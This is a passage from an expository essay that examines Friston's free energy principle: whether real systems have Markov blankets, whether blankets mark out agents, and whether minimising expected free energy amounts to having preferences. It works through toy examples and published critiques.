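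The difficulty goes away if one considers entire histories. If the inside and the outside don't directly influence each other and their noise is independent, then their histories over some period are independent given the blanket's full history over that period and suitable starting conditions. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) use this approach in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, which allows them to drop the assumption of a steady state. However, the blanket is then a record of the past rather than the present condition of a membrane.

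### Three beads on springs

A small example shows how the argument uses a blanket. An external state, a blanket state and an internal state have a joint Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on zero. The *precision matrix*, the inverse of the covariance matrix, then determines all the probabilities. In this example its rows are (2, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 2), in the order external, blanket, internal.

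One could build the system this matrix describes by joining three beads in a row with springs and attaching the end beads to walls with two more springs of the same stiffness. Heat jostles the beads. The three states are the beads' displacements from rest, in units that set the stiffness and k_B T to 1. The left bead is the external state, the middle bead is the blanket and the right bead is the internal state.

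Inverting the matrix gives the end beads a variance of 3/4 each and a covariance of 1/4, so their correlation is 1/3. But they are independent once the middle bead's position, b, is known, because the entries of a Gaussian distribution's precision matrix are the second derivatives of the surprisal, and the corner entry is zero. Given b, each end bead has an average position of b/2 and a variance of 1/2.

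Suppose the middle bead is at 2. The best estimate of the external bead's position is then 1, and the average position of the internal bead is also 1. The two match for every b, so the internal bead's average position gives the best estimate of the external bead's position. The rule that takes one average to the other is the *synchronisation map*.

The map leaves the number unchanged in this row, but not in every row. The middle bead here responds to both of its neighbours, so it is neither a sensory nor an active state under Friston's definitions. In a row of four beads, the second bead is a sensory state and the third is an active state. If the sensory bead is at s, the internal bead's average position is s/3 and the external bead's is s/2, so the map multiplies the internal average by 3/2.

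Nothing in the example is alive. The beads are at equilibrium, so they need no supply of energy, and if a spring breaks, nothing mends it. The example is also symmetrical, since the external bead's average position also matches the best estimate of the internal bead's position. Friston and colleagues accept this symmetry for blankets in general, noting that one could swap the labels and describe the surroundings as tracking the system.

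The match also holds only for averages. At any particular moment, the internal bead is generally some distance from b/2. Using its actual position to estimate the external bead's position would give a mean squared error of 1, which is worse than the 0.75 from always guessing zero.

### From tracking to inference

Not every system with a blanket has a synchronisation map. The path-based paper's main condition is that any two different behaviours of the blanket must go with different average behaviours inside. If no spring connected the internal bead to the middle bead, the internal bead's average position would be zero whatever the other beads did, so it would indicate nothing about them. Linear systems can be tested exactly for this condition. For nonlinear systems, Friston and colleagues argue that many of the possible maps meet it, which is a reason to expect it fairly often but does not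 prove that any given organism meets it. The restatement also requires that the internal states and the active states each outnumber the sensory states. The rows of beads do not meet this requirement, though a larger tangle of beads could.

Where the map exists, the restatement *defines* an estimate q as the distribution of external states that corresponds to the average internal state. This makes the KL divergence term in variational free energy zero, so free energy equals surprisal. The earlier split of the flow already showed that, apart from noise and circulation, the system moves towards lower surprisal, so one can now say that it moves towards lower free energy.

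One can read each position μ of the internal bead as a bell-shaped estimate of the external bead's position, centred on μ with a variance of 1/2. The divergence from the correct distribution is then (μ − b/2)². If the middle bead is at b = 2 and the internal bead is at 1, the divergence is zero. If the internal bead is at 0, the divergence is 1 nat, and the springs reduce it by pulling the bead towards 1. The internal bead therefore moves as if it were correcting an estimate, although only springs are pulling on it.

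In 2013 Friston tried to prove that the estimate and the correct distribution coincide, inferring this from the result that the divergence between them has a gradient of zero. But a zero gradient is not enough, because if an estimate ignored the internal states altogether, the divergence would not vary with them, and the estimate could still be badly wrong. Replacing the inference with a definition closes this gap, but it also means the match between inside and outside is no longer a discovery about the system.

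Friston and colleagues raise a similar worry themselves. Ordinary variational inference reduces the divergence, but their derivation has no divergence to reduce, so they ask whether calling the process inference is just "teleological window-dressing". They answer that the most likely path of the internal states obeys the same equation as a Bayesian filter, an algorithm that engineers use to track moving objects from noisy readings. The equivalence is exact when the flow is linear and approximate over short periods otherwise.

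This mathematical result makes the principle useful for building simulations, but it doesn't establish that the system uses the estimate. The path-based paper argues that internal dynamics are unobservable by construction, so one can say only that they *look as if* they are inferring something.

Active states also tend to move towards lower surprisal, and because they affect the outside, they can change what the sensory states will be. The account of how they do this is called *active inference*. Suppose a thermostat's sensor readings are normally distributed around 20°C, with a standard deviation of 1°C. A reading of 15°C then has a surprisal 12.5 nats higher than a reading of 20°C. When the heater warms the room from 15°C towards 20°C, the surprisal falls, and one can describe the heater as making the readings fit a prediction.

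The prediction comes from what the thermostat usually does. If its owner had set it to 10°C, a reading of 20°C would be surprising. It is a separate question whether such a prediction amounts to wanting a warm room.

The proof for active states also requires that, given the sensory history, the outside carries no further information about the active or internal states. Noise can break this condition. A random twitch in a motor changes the outside directly, so the outside carries information about the motor that the sensory states may lack. Friston and his colleagues therefore prove the result for things whose own states have almost no noise.

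### A simulated soup

Friston tried out the 2013 argument on a simulated "primordial soup" of 128 small subsystems. Each had a position and three chemical-like quantities that varied chaotically. Nearby subsystems influenced each other's chemistry and attracted each other when their chemical states agreed, but they repelled each other strongly at very short range. After 2,048 simulated seconds, he took the eight most interconnected subsystems as the internal states and worked out their blanket from the record of which subsystems had interacted. The blanket surrounded the internal cluster, and its active subsystems supported its sensory ones, much as a cell's skeleton supports its membrane.

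He then tested whether the chemistry of the internal cluster could predict the movements of 82 external subsystems. As a comparison, he repeated the analysis with the external movements reversed in time, which destroys any real link between inside and outside. For five of the 82, the original prediction was better than the best one in the comparison. The most predictable subsystem was the one furthest from the cluster.

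The test provides good evidence that the internal states carried information about events outside. It is weaker evidence of anything like perception, because correlated beads also carry information about each other. Friston also asks whether the internal states were predicting the outside events or causing them, which the test cannot determine.

In another set of runs, he stopped the sensory, active or internal subsystems from influencing their neighbours' chemistry. In each case the structure broke up within 512 seconds, while the undamaged one held together. He describes this as a simple form of autopoiesis. However, the attraction in the model depends on neighbours having similar chemical states, so the cluster would be expected to loosen when their chemistry stops interacting. The simulation shows a structure that depends on continuing interactions among its parts, but this falls short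 of self-production because the subsystems never make or replace one another the way the parts of a cell do in Maturana and Varela's theory.

### Separating agents from objects

If rows of beads can be described as estimating their surroundings, the principle needs a further criterion to identify agents. Friston's suggestions have changed over time. In 2013 he denied that a candle flame could have a Markov blanket, because the flow of gas destroys any pattern of interactions among its molecules almost at once. He also conjectured that living things have blankets with unusually low entropy. Since a stone has low entropy too, he added that living things move among many states but keep returning to a limited set.

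The restatement explains the difference in terms of noise. It contrasts candle flames, which have high entropy, with concierges, which have low entropy, and proposes that living things are *precise*, meaning that random fluctuations have almost no effect on their own states. This is plausible for large things, because fluctuations in many small parts average out. The activity of a single neuron is noisy, but the average over thousands of neurons is much less so. Precision also removes the problem with the internal bead, because a thing without noise stays on its most likely path. However, precision alone doesn't distinguish living things from non-living ones, since a pendulum clock is also precise.

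The path-based paper uses these ideas to classify "particles", its term for anything with internal states and a blanket of the right kind. An *inert* particle has no active states, so its interior cannot affect the outside. The paper's example is the interior of a black hole. Friston and colleagues restrict their claims about inference to *active* particles, which do have active states, arguing that nobody could observe whether an inert one minimises free energy. They think this restriction keeps the principle from implying panpsychism, the view that mind is present everywhere in nature.

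Active particles may be *dissipative*, with random fluctuations in their own states, or *conservative*, the path-based paper's term for precise particles. The paper allows that all large particles may count as conservative. It compares the behaviour of conservative particles to that of a thermostat, so this class is still much wider than what most people would call agents.

Finally, conservative particles may be *ordinary* or *strange*. In an ordinary particle, active states directly influence internal ones. In a strange particle they do not, and the equation for the internal states becomes

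dμ/dt = f_μ(s, μ) + noise,

with no a on the right-hand side and, in the conservative case, negligible noise. The effects of the particle's own actions then reach its interior only through its senses. Someone who moves an arm in the dark, for instance, registers the movement through sensations from the muscles and joints. On the Bayesian reading, the internal states of a strange particle encode an estimate of what it is doing as well as of what is happening around it. The path-based paper argues that this gives strange particles an apparent autonomy or agency, and that they may be suitable for describing sentient behaviour. It also derives a quantity called expected free energy, which such particles appear to minimise when they plan.

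Having to work out one's own actions from their effects seems closer to agency than merely having active states. But the definition still depends on which states influence which, and simple devices can have the right connections. In a thermostat whose controller responds in proportion to the sensor's reading, the heater affects the controller only by warming the room and hence the sensor. If noise is low enough, this thermostat appears to count as a strange particle. One could reply that its internal states are too few or too simple, and the restatement's size requirement might exclude it. But then the distinction between agents and objects would depend largely on complexity and less on the boundary.

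### Where thermodynamics comes in

The derivation relies less on energy than the principle's name suggests. The quantities in its equations could be temperatures, concentrations or anything else that changes smoothly with some noise. The derivation assumes a steady state but doesn't require that state to be out of equilibrium, so the beads could serve as an example.

Nonequilibrium enters through the circulating part of the flow. In quantities like positions and concentrations, a lasting circulation needs a continuing supply of energy. Friston and colleagues connect circulation with life by pointing out that it dominates when noise is low, so precise things should show cycles, such as brain rhythms, breathing and the daily cycle. Temperature also matters, because in simple physical systems the size of the random fluctuations is proportional to it.

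In 2013 Friston wrote that organisms resist the second law of thermodynamics by bounding the entropy of their sensory states. The restatement calls it "disingenuous" to say that the principle explains this resistance. The second law applies to closed systems, whereas anything with sensory and active states is open. The derivation also works equally well for things with high or low entropy, so it cannot explain why organisms have low entropy. The restatement notes that the entropy term in variational free energy is the entropy of the estimate of the outside, not of the system itself. Reducing variational free energy tends to raise that entropy while usually lowering the entropy of the internal states.

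Variational free energy is also linked to physical energy through the energy used to process information. It equals *complexity* minus *accuracy*. Complexity is the KL divergence between the estimate and the probabilities that held before the observation, so it measures how far the observation has moved the estimate. According to the restatement, keeping complexity low allows greater thermodynamic and metabolic efficiency, by Landauer's principle.

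When the bacterium's food receptor fires, the estimated probability of food nearby rises from 0.5 to 0.8, a complexity of 0.193 nats. If the cell stored this estimate as a matching change in the probabilities of some molecule's two states, Landauer's bound would require it to release at least 0.193 k_B T of heat, or about 8 × 10^-22 joules at 300 K. That is roughly a hundredth of the energy a cell gets from splitting one molecule of ATP, its usual energy carrier. Real cells probably use far more than the minimum. But this is the energy needed to register something about the outside, and the derivation has no corresponding term for the energy needed to rebuild the membrane.

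## Do real systems have Markov blankets, and do these mark out agents?

Friston's derivation starts from a system that already has a Markov blanket, so it applies to a bacterium only if the bacterium has one. This requires the inside and outside of the cell to be statistically independent given the state of its membrane. The membrane doesn't guarantee this independence, even though everything that enters or leaves the cell has to cross it. Researchers dispute how often real systems meet this condition, and whether meeting it would contribute at all to making a system an agent.

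### A barrier is not yet a blanket

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, pointed out that Friston and his colleagues used the term "Markov blanket" for two different conditions. The first rules out certain direct influences, and the second requires the inside and the outside to be statistically independent given the blanket. Friston's 2013 argument began from the first condition, while later papers stated the second. Biehl and colleagues proved that neither condition implies the other.

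The one-way sensor described earlier, in which the outside η drives a sensor s and the sensor drives the inside μ, shows how the two come apart. At steady state the variances and covariances stop changing, which gives an equation for each of them. The solutions needed here are

Var(η) = 1, Var(s) = 3/2, Cov(η, s) = 1/2, Cov(s, μ) = 7/8, Cov(η, μ) = 1/4.

For Gaussian variables, the covariance that remains once one knows the sensor's state is

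Cov(η, μ | s) = Cov(η, μ) − Cov(η, s) Cov(s, μ) / Var(s) = 1/4 − 7/24 = −1/24.

This is the −0.042 given earlier, and it is negative because the internal state lags behind the sensor. Suppose the sensor reads 1 and the external state is unusually high. The sensor has probably been rising, so it was lower a moment ago, and the internal state will therefore tend to be lower than usual for that reading.

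The leak in this chain is small. Taking the sensor into account changes the correlation between outside and inside from 0.18 to −0.04, which removes about 95% of the variance they share. Biehl and colleagues give a worse case with one external, one sensory, one active and one internal variable, where every influence that Friston's scheme permits is present with a strength of −2/3. From their figures, the outside and inside still correlate at about 0.15 given both blanket variables. They also found a system with the opposite failure. Its inside and outside influence each other directly, but they are independent given the blanket because the direct influence happens to cancel the correlation that the other links produce.

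They also criticize the 2013 step from a zero gradient to a correct estimate. In their counterexample, the estimate can be arbitrarily far from the correct distribution. They accept that the newer version, which reads the estimate off the *average* internal state for each blanket state, avoids this objection. But that average depends only on the blanket, so it cannot carry any information about the outside that the blanket lacks. In the row of three beads, guessing the external bead's position from the middle bead gives a mean squared error of 0.5, while the best guess from the internal bead gives 0.67, not much better than the 0.75 from always guessing zero. The middle bead is therefore a better candidate than the internal bead for encoding a belief about the external bead, if either does.

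Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, conceded that neither condition implies the other, but replied that the principle had only ever applied to systems that meet both, which early versions had failed to make explicit. They then used the ban on circulation across the blanket, mentioned earlier, to work out a form of the flow that meets both conditions, and said that the counterexamples do not have this form. It still allows circulation within each side, so an animal can have an internal pacemaker for its breathing, and the air can vibrate together with an eardrum.

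The disagreement is partly about what the remaining systems look like. Biehl and colleagues showed that a stricter ban on circulation, adopted in one of Friston's later papers, forces the four kinds of state into a row. The sensory states then cannot directly affect the interior, and the active states cannot directly affect the outside, so it is doubtful that their names fit. Friston and colleagues treat such a row as a valid special case, and perhaps a common one. In their picture of a cell, the membrane shields the filaments beneath it from the outside, and the filaments separate the membrane from the interior.

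The reply preserves the theorem, but it means one has to check each system for a Markov blanket, since having a membrane does not guarantee one.

### How rare are exact blankets?

*How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021) examines how many systems would pass such a check, using linear systems with noise and weak coupling, which are simple enough for exact calculation. It finds that the two requirements, a blanket and the right restrictions on circulation, hold only in "a very narrow space of parameters". They fail elsewhere because the outside affects the interior through the senses, and the interior affects the outside through action. Over time, this loop builds up correlations that the present state of the senses and actuators does not capture.

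The systems that pass need a kind of symmetry between perception and action. The row of beads passes because each spring pulls equally on both of its ends. Aguilera and colleagues consider this symmetry highly unusual for living things. A bacterium, for instance, affects the sugar in a pond very differently from how the sugar affects the bacterium. The easiest examples of an exact blanket are among the least lifelike, which is awkward for the theory.

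They raise a second objection that would hold even if blankets were common. A central step treats the change in a system's average state as if it were the average of the changes at a given blanket state. That average discards the system's history, which affects what it will do next. They compare this with saying that the organisms in a population maximise, on average, the number of genes they pass on. Even if that is true, it is very little help in predicting how a particular organism will behave.

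Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, agreed that earlier papers had been ambiguous about how a system's most likely state moves, but thought Aguilera and colleagues had misunderstood how surprisal and variational free energy are related. Linear systems are also a narrow sample, so *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) examines two standard nonlinear models: a pair of coupled Lorenz systems (each a set of chaotic equations) and a network of switching units. Sparse connections did not guarantee a blanket in either model.

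Supporters of the principle have mostly responded by arguing that small systems give the wrong impression. Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, agree that missing links do not guarantee a blanket, and give the exact condition under which they do. If the internal state of a linear system has no direct effect on the external state, the two are independent given the blanket exactly when

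Σ Q_ηi H_iμ = 0,

where the sum runs over all the states i other than the external one. Q_ηi is the strength of the circulation between the external state and state i, and H_iμ measures the statistical coupling between state i and the internal state. In the one-way chain the sum comes to 4/109, or about 0.04.

They then suggest why the sum might vanish in large systems. If each part interacts with only a few others, both lists of numbers are almost all zeros, and their few non-zero entries will rarely be in the same places. If two lists each have five non-zero entries placed at random, the chance that none coincide is about 19% when the lists have 20 places and about 97.5% when they have 1,000.

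The argument's weak point is its assumption that the non-zero entries are "placed at random". A molecule deep inside a cell and one far outside it have no neighbours in common, and the argument works well for them. But two molecules on either side of the same patch of membrane interact with the same bits of membrane, so their non-zero entries are likely to coincide. These pairs matter most for deciding whether the membrane is a blanket. Heins and Da Costa say that their assumption about local interactions still needs to be checked in realistic models.

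*Weak Markov Blankets in High-Dimensional, Sparsely-Coupled Random Dynamical Systems* (Sakthivadivel, 2022) makes a more ambitious argument. It relaxes the definition so that the inside and the outside may exchange something directly, as long as the exchange stays within limits, and argues that such "weak" blankets are ubiquitous in high-dimensional systems. Roughly, a large system has so much room that most of its parts barely affect one another. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) supports the same conclusion with an index of how far a system departs from an exact blanket. The index tends to zero as the number of dimensions grows, although blankets remain rare in small systems.

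If this is right, most things large enough to see have something close to a Markov blanket, which answers the objection that blankets are rare. But a boulder has about as many dimensions as a walrus, so the more successful the argument is, the less a blanket helps distinguish agents from other large objects.

### Spots that grow and divide

None of these calculations involves anything that looks much like an organism. Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, a single-author preprint, tests for a blanket in something that does. In 1993 Pearson showed that a simple model of two reacting chemicals produces spots that grow, stretch and split in two. The model is

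∂u/∂t = D_u∇²u − uv² + F(1 − u)

∂v/∂t = D_v∇²v + uv² − (F + k)v.

Here u is the concentration of a food chemical and v is the concentration of an activator, which uses up food to make more of itself. The first term in each line describes diffusion, F is the rate at which new food arrives, and F + k is the rate at which the activator disappears. A spot is a patch where the activator concentration is high. When crowded, spots compete for food and some die. They have no membrane, but they sustain themselves by taking in food. Barandiaran treats similar chemical spots as a borderline case between storms and agents.

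Pearson took the average activator level in a spot's core as the internal state and the average in a ring just outside the spot as the external state. His candidate blanket was the *flux*, the net amount of each chemical that diffuses across the spot's edge. He sampled about 96,000 spots from 500 snapshots of one long run, and repeated the linear test on 2,500 separate runs.

Two preliminary checks went fairly well. The spots move slowly, by about 3% of their radius in the time the background chemistry takes to settle, although the flux changes at least as fast as the surroundings. In every case food flowed in and activator flowed out, which looks like a division into sensing and acting. Pearson gives this little weight because he had defined a spot as a place rich in activator and low in food, so diffusion would almost inevitably produce these flows.

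The main test gave a mixed result at first. The correlation between internal and external states weakened from −0.24 to −0.19 once he took flux into account. This removed about 38–40% of their shared variance, depending on the set of runs, whereas taking the sensor into account in the one-way chain removed 95%.

Correlation detects only linear relationships, so Pearson also estimated mutual information, which detects any kind of dependence. It was 0.075 nats without conditioning. If the flux were a blanket, conditioning on it should have reduced the mutual information to zero, but the estimate rose to 0.130 nats, and it rose in all 20 subsamples he tried.

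His explanation is that flux is a *collider*, which in statistics means a joint effect of two causes, like the wet lawn in the earlier example. Diffusion across an edge depends on the difference in concentration between its two sides. If that difference is fixed at 2, an inside concentration of 5 means an outside concentration of 3, and 6 means 4. Fixing the flux therefore makes the two concentrations dependent, even if they were independent before.

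This suggests that flux was a poor choice of blanket, and Pearson tried the concentrations at the spot's edge instead. These reduced the mutual information by about a fifth, to 0.061 nats, which is still far too high for a blanket. The failure also persisted in checks for crowding, spot size and life-cycle stage, and when the spots' outlines were drawn differently, although the linear effect was then weaker.

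He then asked how much of the surrounding fluid one would have to include to separate the inside from what lies beyond. The table gives the remaining dependence, in nats, for bands of different widths around the edge of a spot, whose radius is about 21 pixels. For comparison, he repeated the calculation on disks of the same size where there was no spot.

| | No band, only flux | 8 pixels | 16 pixels | 24 pixels | 40 pixels |
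|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spots | 0.173 | 0.092 | 0.032 | 0.000 | 0.004 |
| Disks without a spot | 0.217 | 0.018 | −0.008 | −0.006 | −0.006 |

(The true quantity cannot be negative, so the minus signs reflect estimation error.) A band about as wide as the spot's radius works as a blanket, or very nearly. This fits the reply that large systems have approximate blankets. But an empty patch of fluid has one too, and needs a thinner band. The blanket exists because diffusion acts over short distances, so one cannot infer from it whether a spot is there.

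How much this result counts against the free energy principle depends on the version of the principle. The test concerns a single moment, whereas the path-based version uses the blanket's whole history. Friston's equations also assume random noise, which the model lacks. Pearson averages the internal and external states over whole regions, but averaging can only hide a dependence, not create one, at least if the outlines of the regions do not depend on the values measured. This reasoning does not apply to his choice of blanket, and a more detailed description of the edge might do better than the two he tried. He also studied only one setting of the model. He rightly concludes only that a thin blanket defined at the spot's edge fails and that a thick one is not special.

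He also computed a variational free energy for the spots, which rises as a spot approaches division and falls sharply afterwards. A cruder score, which measures how far a spot's profile differs from the average profile, also follows this life cycle. Neither measure shows that the spots infer anything, since one could compute both for a system that infers nothing. Pearson did not compute an absolute thermodynamic free energy or rate of entropy production, because the model's key reaction runs in only one direction, which makes the rate of entropy production infinite unless one adds a reverse reaction.

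Exact blankets seem scarce and approximate ones plentiful, so one might prefer to measure how good a blanket is. Possati (2025), in *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization*, gives each point in space a value between 0 and 1 for how close the inside and outside are to being independent, given a local blanket. This seems a sensible way to describe Pearson's spots. Possati also claims that where the value is 1, no inference is possible because no information connects the two sides. This does not follow, because information can still pass through the blanket. In the row of three beads, the end beads are exactly independent given the middle one, yet their positions have a correlation of 1/3.

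### Modelling tools or real borders?

Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that finding an exact blanket around a bacterium would not settle where the bacterium ends. They distinguish two meanings of the term. A *Pearl blanket* is a feature of a statistical model. Researchers use it to decide which variables to look at and which to ignore, and it can change when the model does. For example, adding the sunlight falling on the sensor to a model of a thermostat may change a variable's blanket, even though the thermostat is the same. A *Friston blanket* is supposed to be a border in the world, through which a system senses and acts.

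Bruineberg and colleagues argue that writers on the free energy principle shift, without noticing, between treating a Markov blanket as part of a statistical model and treating it as a real boundary in the world. Pearl blankets, the statistical kind, have a good record in statistics and machine learning, but that record does not support claims about where minds or organisms end. Supporters have nonetheless used blankets to argue about whether the mind extends beyond the skull, and even to defend the Gaia hypothesis, on which the Earth regulates itself somewhat like an organism. Bruineberg and colleagues say that supporters can either keep the uncontroversial statistical notion, which settles no such question, or add premises about what makes a border real, in which case their conclusions depend mostly on those premises.

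They describe the choice as one between two research programmes. In "inference with a model", scientists use Bayesian tools to describe a system, much as an astronomer might use them to predict a comet's path without supposing that the comet infers anything. A neuroscientist who asks which model an animal's brain uses also belongs to this programme, because the blanket is still a feature of a model. In "inference within a model", the system itself is the model, and its physical border is literally the blanket. Only the second programme could establish where an agent ends, and the mathematics alone cannot justify that programme.

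The journal published about three dozen commentaries, which disagree widely. Sánchez-Cañizares (2022), in *Markov blankets as boundary conditions*, takes the realist side and argues that blankets can be more than tools. Whether they are real depends on how physics separates any system from its environment, and he thinks this requires a realist view of science in general. Another commentator accepts that a blanket gives no single border between an agent and its surroundings, but argues that we should not expect a general theory of agents to supply one. On this view, extra assumptions are a normal part of science and do not make blankets fictional.

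Others thought that Bruineberg and colleagues had conceded too much. One commentary denied that inference within a model exists, and another argued that blankets fail when one considers evolution. Another commentator, by contrast, agreed that blankets do not determine what objectively exists but saw no harm in that.

Sánchez-Cañizares has a point, because physicists also choose where to draw a system's border when they study a gas or a planet, and few conclude from this that the system isn't real. But physicists can usually say why one border is more useful than another. Self-maintenance accounts give such a reason for cells: the membrane is the cell's border because the cell makes and repairs it. Someone could add this premise to the free energy principle and get a real border, but the border would then be the cell's own because the cell repairs it, not because of statistical independence.

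In *The Markov blanket trick* (2021), Raja, Valluri and colleagues make the related complaint that researchers can fit a blanket to almost anything once they know what they want to find. As Pearson summarises their argument, imposing a blanket after the fact lets researchers redescribe any dynamics as inference, which makes the theory's claims hard to test. For this reason, Pearson kept flux as his main blanket variable even after edge concentration had done better. His disks without a spot also help to answer the complaint, since they show what a researcher would find by drawing a border around nothing in particular. Few discussions of blankets include such a comparison.

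### Looking for blankets in data

Letting a computer choose the border is one way to make the choice less arbitrary. Beck and Ramstead describe a method for this in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025). The method takes a record of the behavior of many small elements over time, such as the positions of particles, and labels each element as currently belonging to the inside of an object, to its blanket or to the surroundings.

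Trying every labelling is impractical. With three labels, 20 elements can be labelled in about 3.5 billion ways, and the labels may change from one moment to the next. The method avoids this search by assuming that a few hidden, large-scale variables drive all the elements. These variables form an inside, a blanket and an outside, with no direct influence between the inside and the outside, and each element follows just one of them at a time. The algorithm then alternates between estimating the labels and refining its model of the large-scale variables until the two fit each other and the data.

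Elements can change their labels, but an internal element cannot become external without first joining the blanket. The chance of a change depends only on the large-scale blanket variables. Because labels can change, an object can exchange matter with its surroundings, as a cell does, or travel through a medium, as a wave does. This also partly addresses the researcher Abram Demski's objection that a fixed set of variables cannot follow an agent that moves.

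Beck and Ramstead ran the method on Newton's cradle (the desk toy with swinging steel balls), a burning fuse, the Lorenz equations and a simulated cell. Because the labels can move, the fuse's burning front can count as an object even though its material keeps changing. Friston, by contrast, had denied in 2013 that a candle flame could have a blanket.

The method assumes that a system has a blanket and returns the best fit, so it doesn't test whether one exists. That leaves it open to Raja and colleagues' complaint, although one could check the assumption by seeing whether models without a blanket predict new data just as well. A good fit would show that dividing the system this way gives a compact description of its behaviour, which is useful whether or not one thinks the border is real.

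The method finds objects and can sort them into types by how their blankets behave, so it might well put a simulated cell and a steel ball in different groups. But it does not identify either group as agents. A researcher would have to judge that by some standard other than having a blanket, because the steel ball has one too.

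## Does minimising free energy amount to wanting something?

A fish that survives for long spends nearly all its time in water, so being in water has low surprisal for a fish and lying on a riverbank has high surprisal. Under the free energy principle, one can describe the fish as acting to keep its surprisal low. Researchers who use active inference often also treat the low-surprisal states as the ones the fish prefers. The strength of a preference for one state over another is then the difference between their surprisals. By this measure, the thermostat set to 20°C prefers 20°C to 15°C by 12.5 nats.

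The fish example comes from a textbook by Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston, which Lundh (2026) reviews for psychologists in *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*. The conclusion that it wants to be in water sounds right for a fish, but a pebble on the riverbed is usually in water too. A want directs behaviour, and a record of where something spends its time doesn't show that any of its states does that.

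### Scoring a plan

Surprisal at the present moment is not much help in choosing between plans, so active inference also uses *expected free energy*. Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, define it in a way that amounts to the following, for a plan a:

G(a) = KL[q(s|a) ‖ p(s)] + average of H[p(o|s)].

Here s is what happens outside the system and o is what the system observes. The distribution q(s|a) is a prediction of what will happen if the system follows plan a. The distribution p(s) represents the system's preferences by giving a higher probability to events the system prefers. A modeller enters this distribution as a *prior*, the probabilities that the model starts out with.

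*Risk*, the KL term, measures how far the predicted events diverge from the preferred ones. *Ambiguity*, the entropy term, measures how uncertain the observations would be even to someone who knew what was happening outside. The bacterium's food receptor from earlier, which gives the right signal 80% of the time, has an ambiguity of 0.5 nats, and a perfect receptor would have none. Da Costa and colleagues compare avoiding ambiguity to looking first under the streetlight for keys lost at night, because they would be visible there.

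Economists usually represent preferences by giving each outcome a number, its utility, and recommend the plan with the highest average, or *expected utility*. If the utility of an event is ln p(s), the formula becomes

G(a) = −(expected utility) − H[q(s|a)] + ambiguity.

The two methods therefore rank plans in the same order if the last two terms have the same sum for every plan. This happens, for example, when the result of each plan is certain and all the results are equally easy to observe. The methods also agree on the best plan if the preferences are strong enough to outweigh any differences in those terms.

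Minimising expected free energy and maximising expected utility can favour different plans. Suppose an animal's preferred distribution, p(s), gives a probability of 0.9 to being fed and 0.1 to being hungry, and the animal can always tell which state it is in. One plan guarantees a meal, and another leads to a meal nine times in ten. If utility is the natural log of preferred probability, the guaranteed meal has the higher expected utility, −0.105 against −0.325. But it also has the higher expected free energy, 0.105 against zero, because the gamble's outcomes match the preferred distribution exactly. A system that minimises expected free energy therefore chooses the gamble, even though it will go hungry one time in ten. A modeller can prevent this by raising the preferred probability of being fed to 0.999, but the example shows that p(s) sets a target for how often each outcome occurs and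 doesn't just rank the outcomes.

Da Costa and colleagues compare active inference with maximising expected reward in a simulated T-shaped maze. One of the top arms pays $1,000 for each step spent there, and the other costs $1,000. A cue at the bottom shows which arm pays. The agent starts in the middle and has two moves. In their account, the active inference agent goes to the cue and then collects $1,000, while an agent that maximises expected reward makes its first move at random, because every location has an expected reward of zero.

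That comparison is unfair to the reward maximiser because it covers only the first move. Over both moves, going to the cue first earns $1,000 for certain. Trying a top arm first earns either $2,000 or nothing, which also averages $1,000, and staying put and then guessing earns nothing on average. A reward maximiser that plans both moves would therefore never stay put, and would go to the cue if it were even slightly risk-averse. The risk term also may not explain the active inference agent's caution, because the maze assigns the gain and the loss log-preferences of equal size and opposite sign, which cancel out in the average.

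Da Costa and colleagues point out that small changes to the rewards, such as counting the loss as $1,001, make the reward maximiser behave just like the active inference agent. They fairly object that these adjustments are arbitrary, but someone also has to choose the numbers in p(s). An observer who saw only the agent's moves could not tell which of the two methods, or which numbers, produced them.

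### What a weathervane prefers

Da Costa and colleagues also claim to derive expected free energy from physical assumptions. They begin with a single probability distribution over everything the agent and its surroundings might do. The probabilities of future events given the past and a course of action are the agent's *predictions*. They "interpret" the probabilities given only the past as its *preferences*. They show that, under their assumptions, the expected free energy of a course of action equals the negative logarithm of its probability, so the agent is most likely to do whatever has the lowest expected free energy.

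A weathervane shows how little this requires. One of the assumptions is that the agent is precise, so that it adds no randomness of its own, and a well-oiled vane meets it. Suppose the wind comes from the west 90% of the time and from the east 10%. Pointing west then has an expected free energy of −ln 0.9, or 0.105 nats, and pointing east has one of 2.303. So the vane counts as preferring a west wind. (Ambiguity plays no part, because the wind completely determines what the vane registers.)

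Pointing west does not seem to be something the vane does, but the equation cannot establish this. Its derivation starts by dividing the agent's states into those it has agency over and those it does not, so anyone applying the equation must already know what the system controls. The equation also uses ordinary conditional probabilities, which do not distinguish causes from correlations. If the vane points west, the wind is certain to be from the west, but turning the vane by hand will not change the wind.

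In simulations, researchers can avoid both problems by writing the predictions and the preferences separately, in which case the preferences come from whoever writes the model. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, a 2018 paper, shows that an agent that minimises free energy ends up with accurate beliefs about its surroundings, but changes those surroundings to suit itself only if it has prior preferences.

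### An animal that is usually hungry

Suppose an animal is hungry 70% of the time and fed 30% of the time. Being hungry then has a surprisal of 0.357 nats, and being fed 1.204. If low surprisal indicates preference, the animal prefers hunger by ln(7/3), or about 0.85 nats. Using expected free energy does not solve this problem if the preferences are derived from the same frequencies. With no ambiguity, a plan that guarantees food scores 1.204 and one that guarantees hunger scores 0.357, where lower is better. The best possible plan scores zero and keeps the animal hungry exactly 70% of the time.

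The usual reply is that an organism's preferences depend on what kind of organism it is, not on its recent history. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) describes agents as having prior beliefs that define what surprises them. Some of these are innate and come from natural selection, such as an aversion to low blood sugar or dehydration, and others are learned. In the passages Lundh quotes from the textbook, Parr, Pezzulo and Friston say that an organism's model must specify the conditions the organism needs as well as copy the outside world. They call this an "optimism bias" because the organism in effect expects those conditions.

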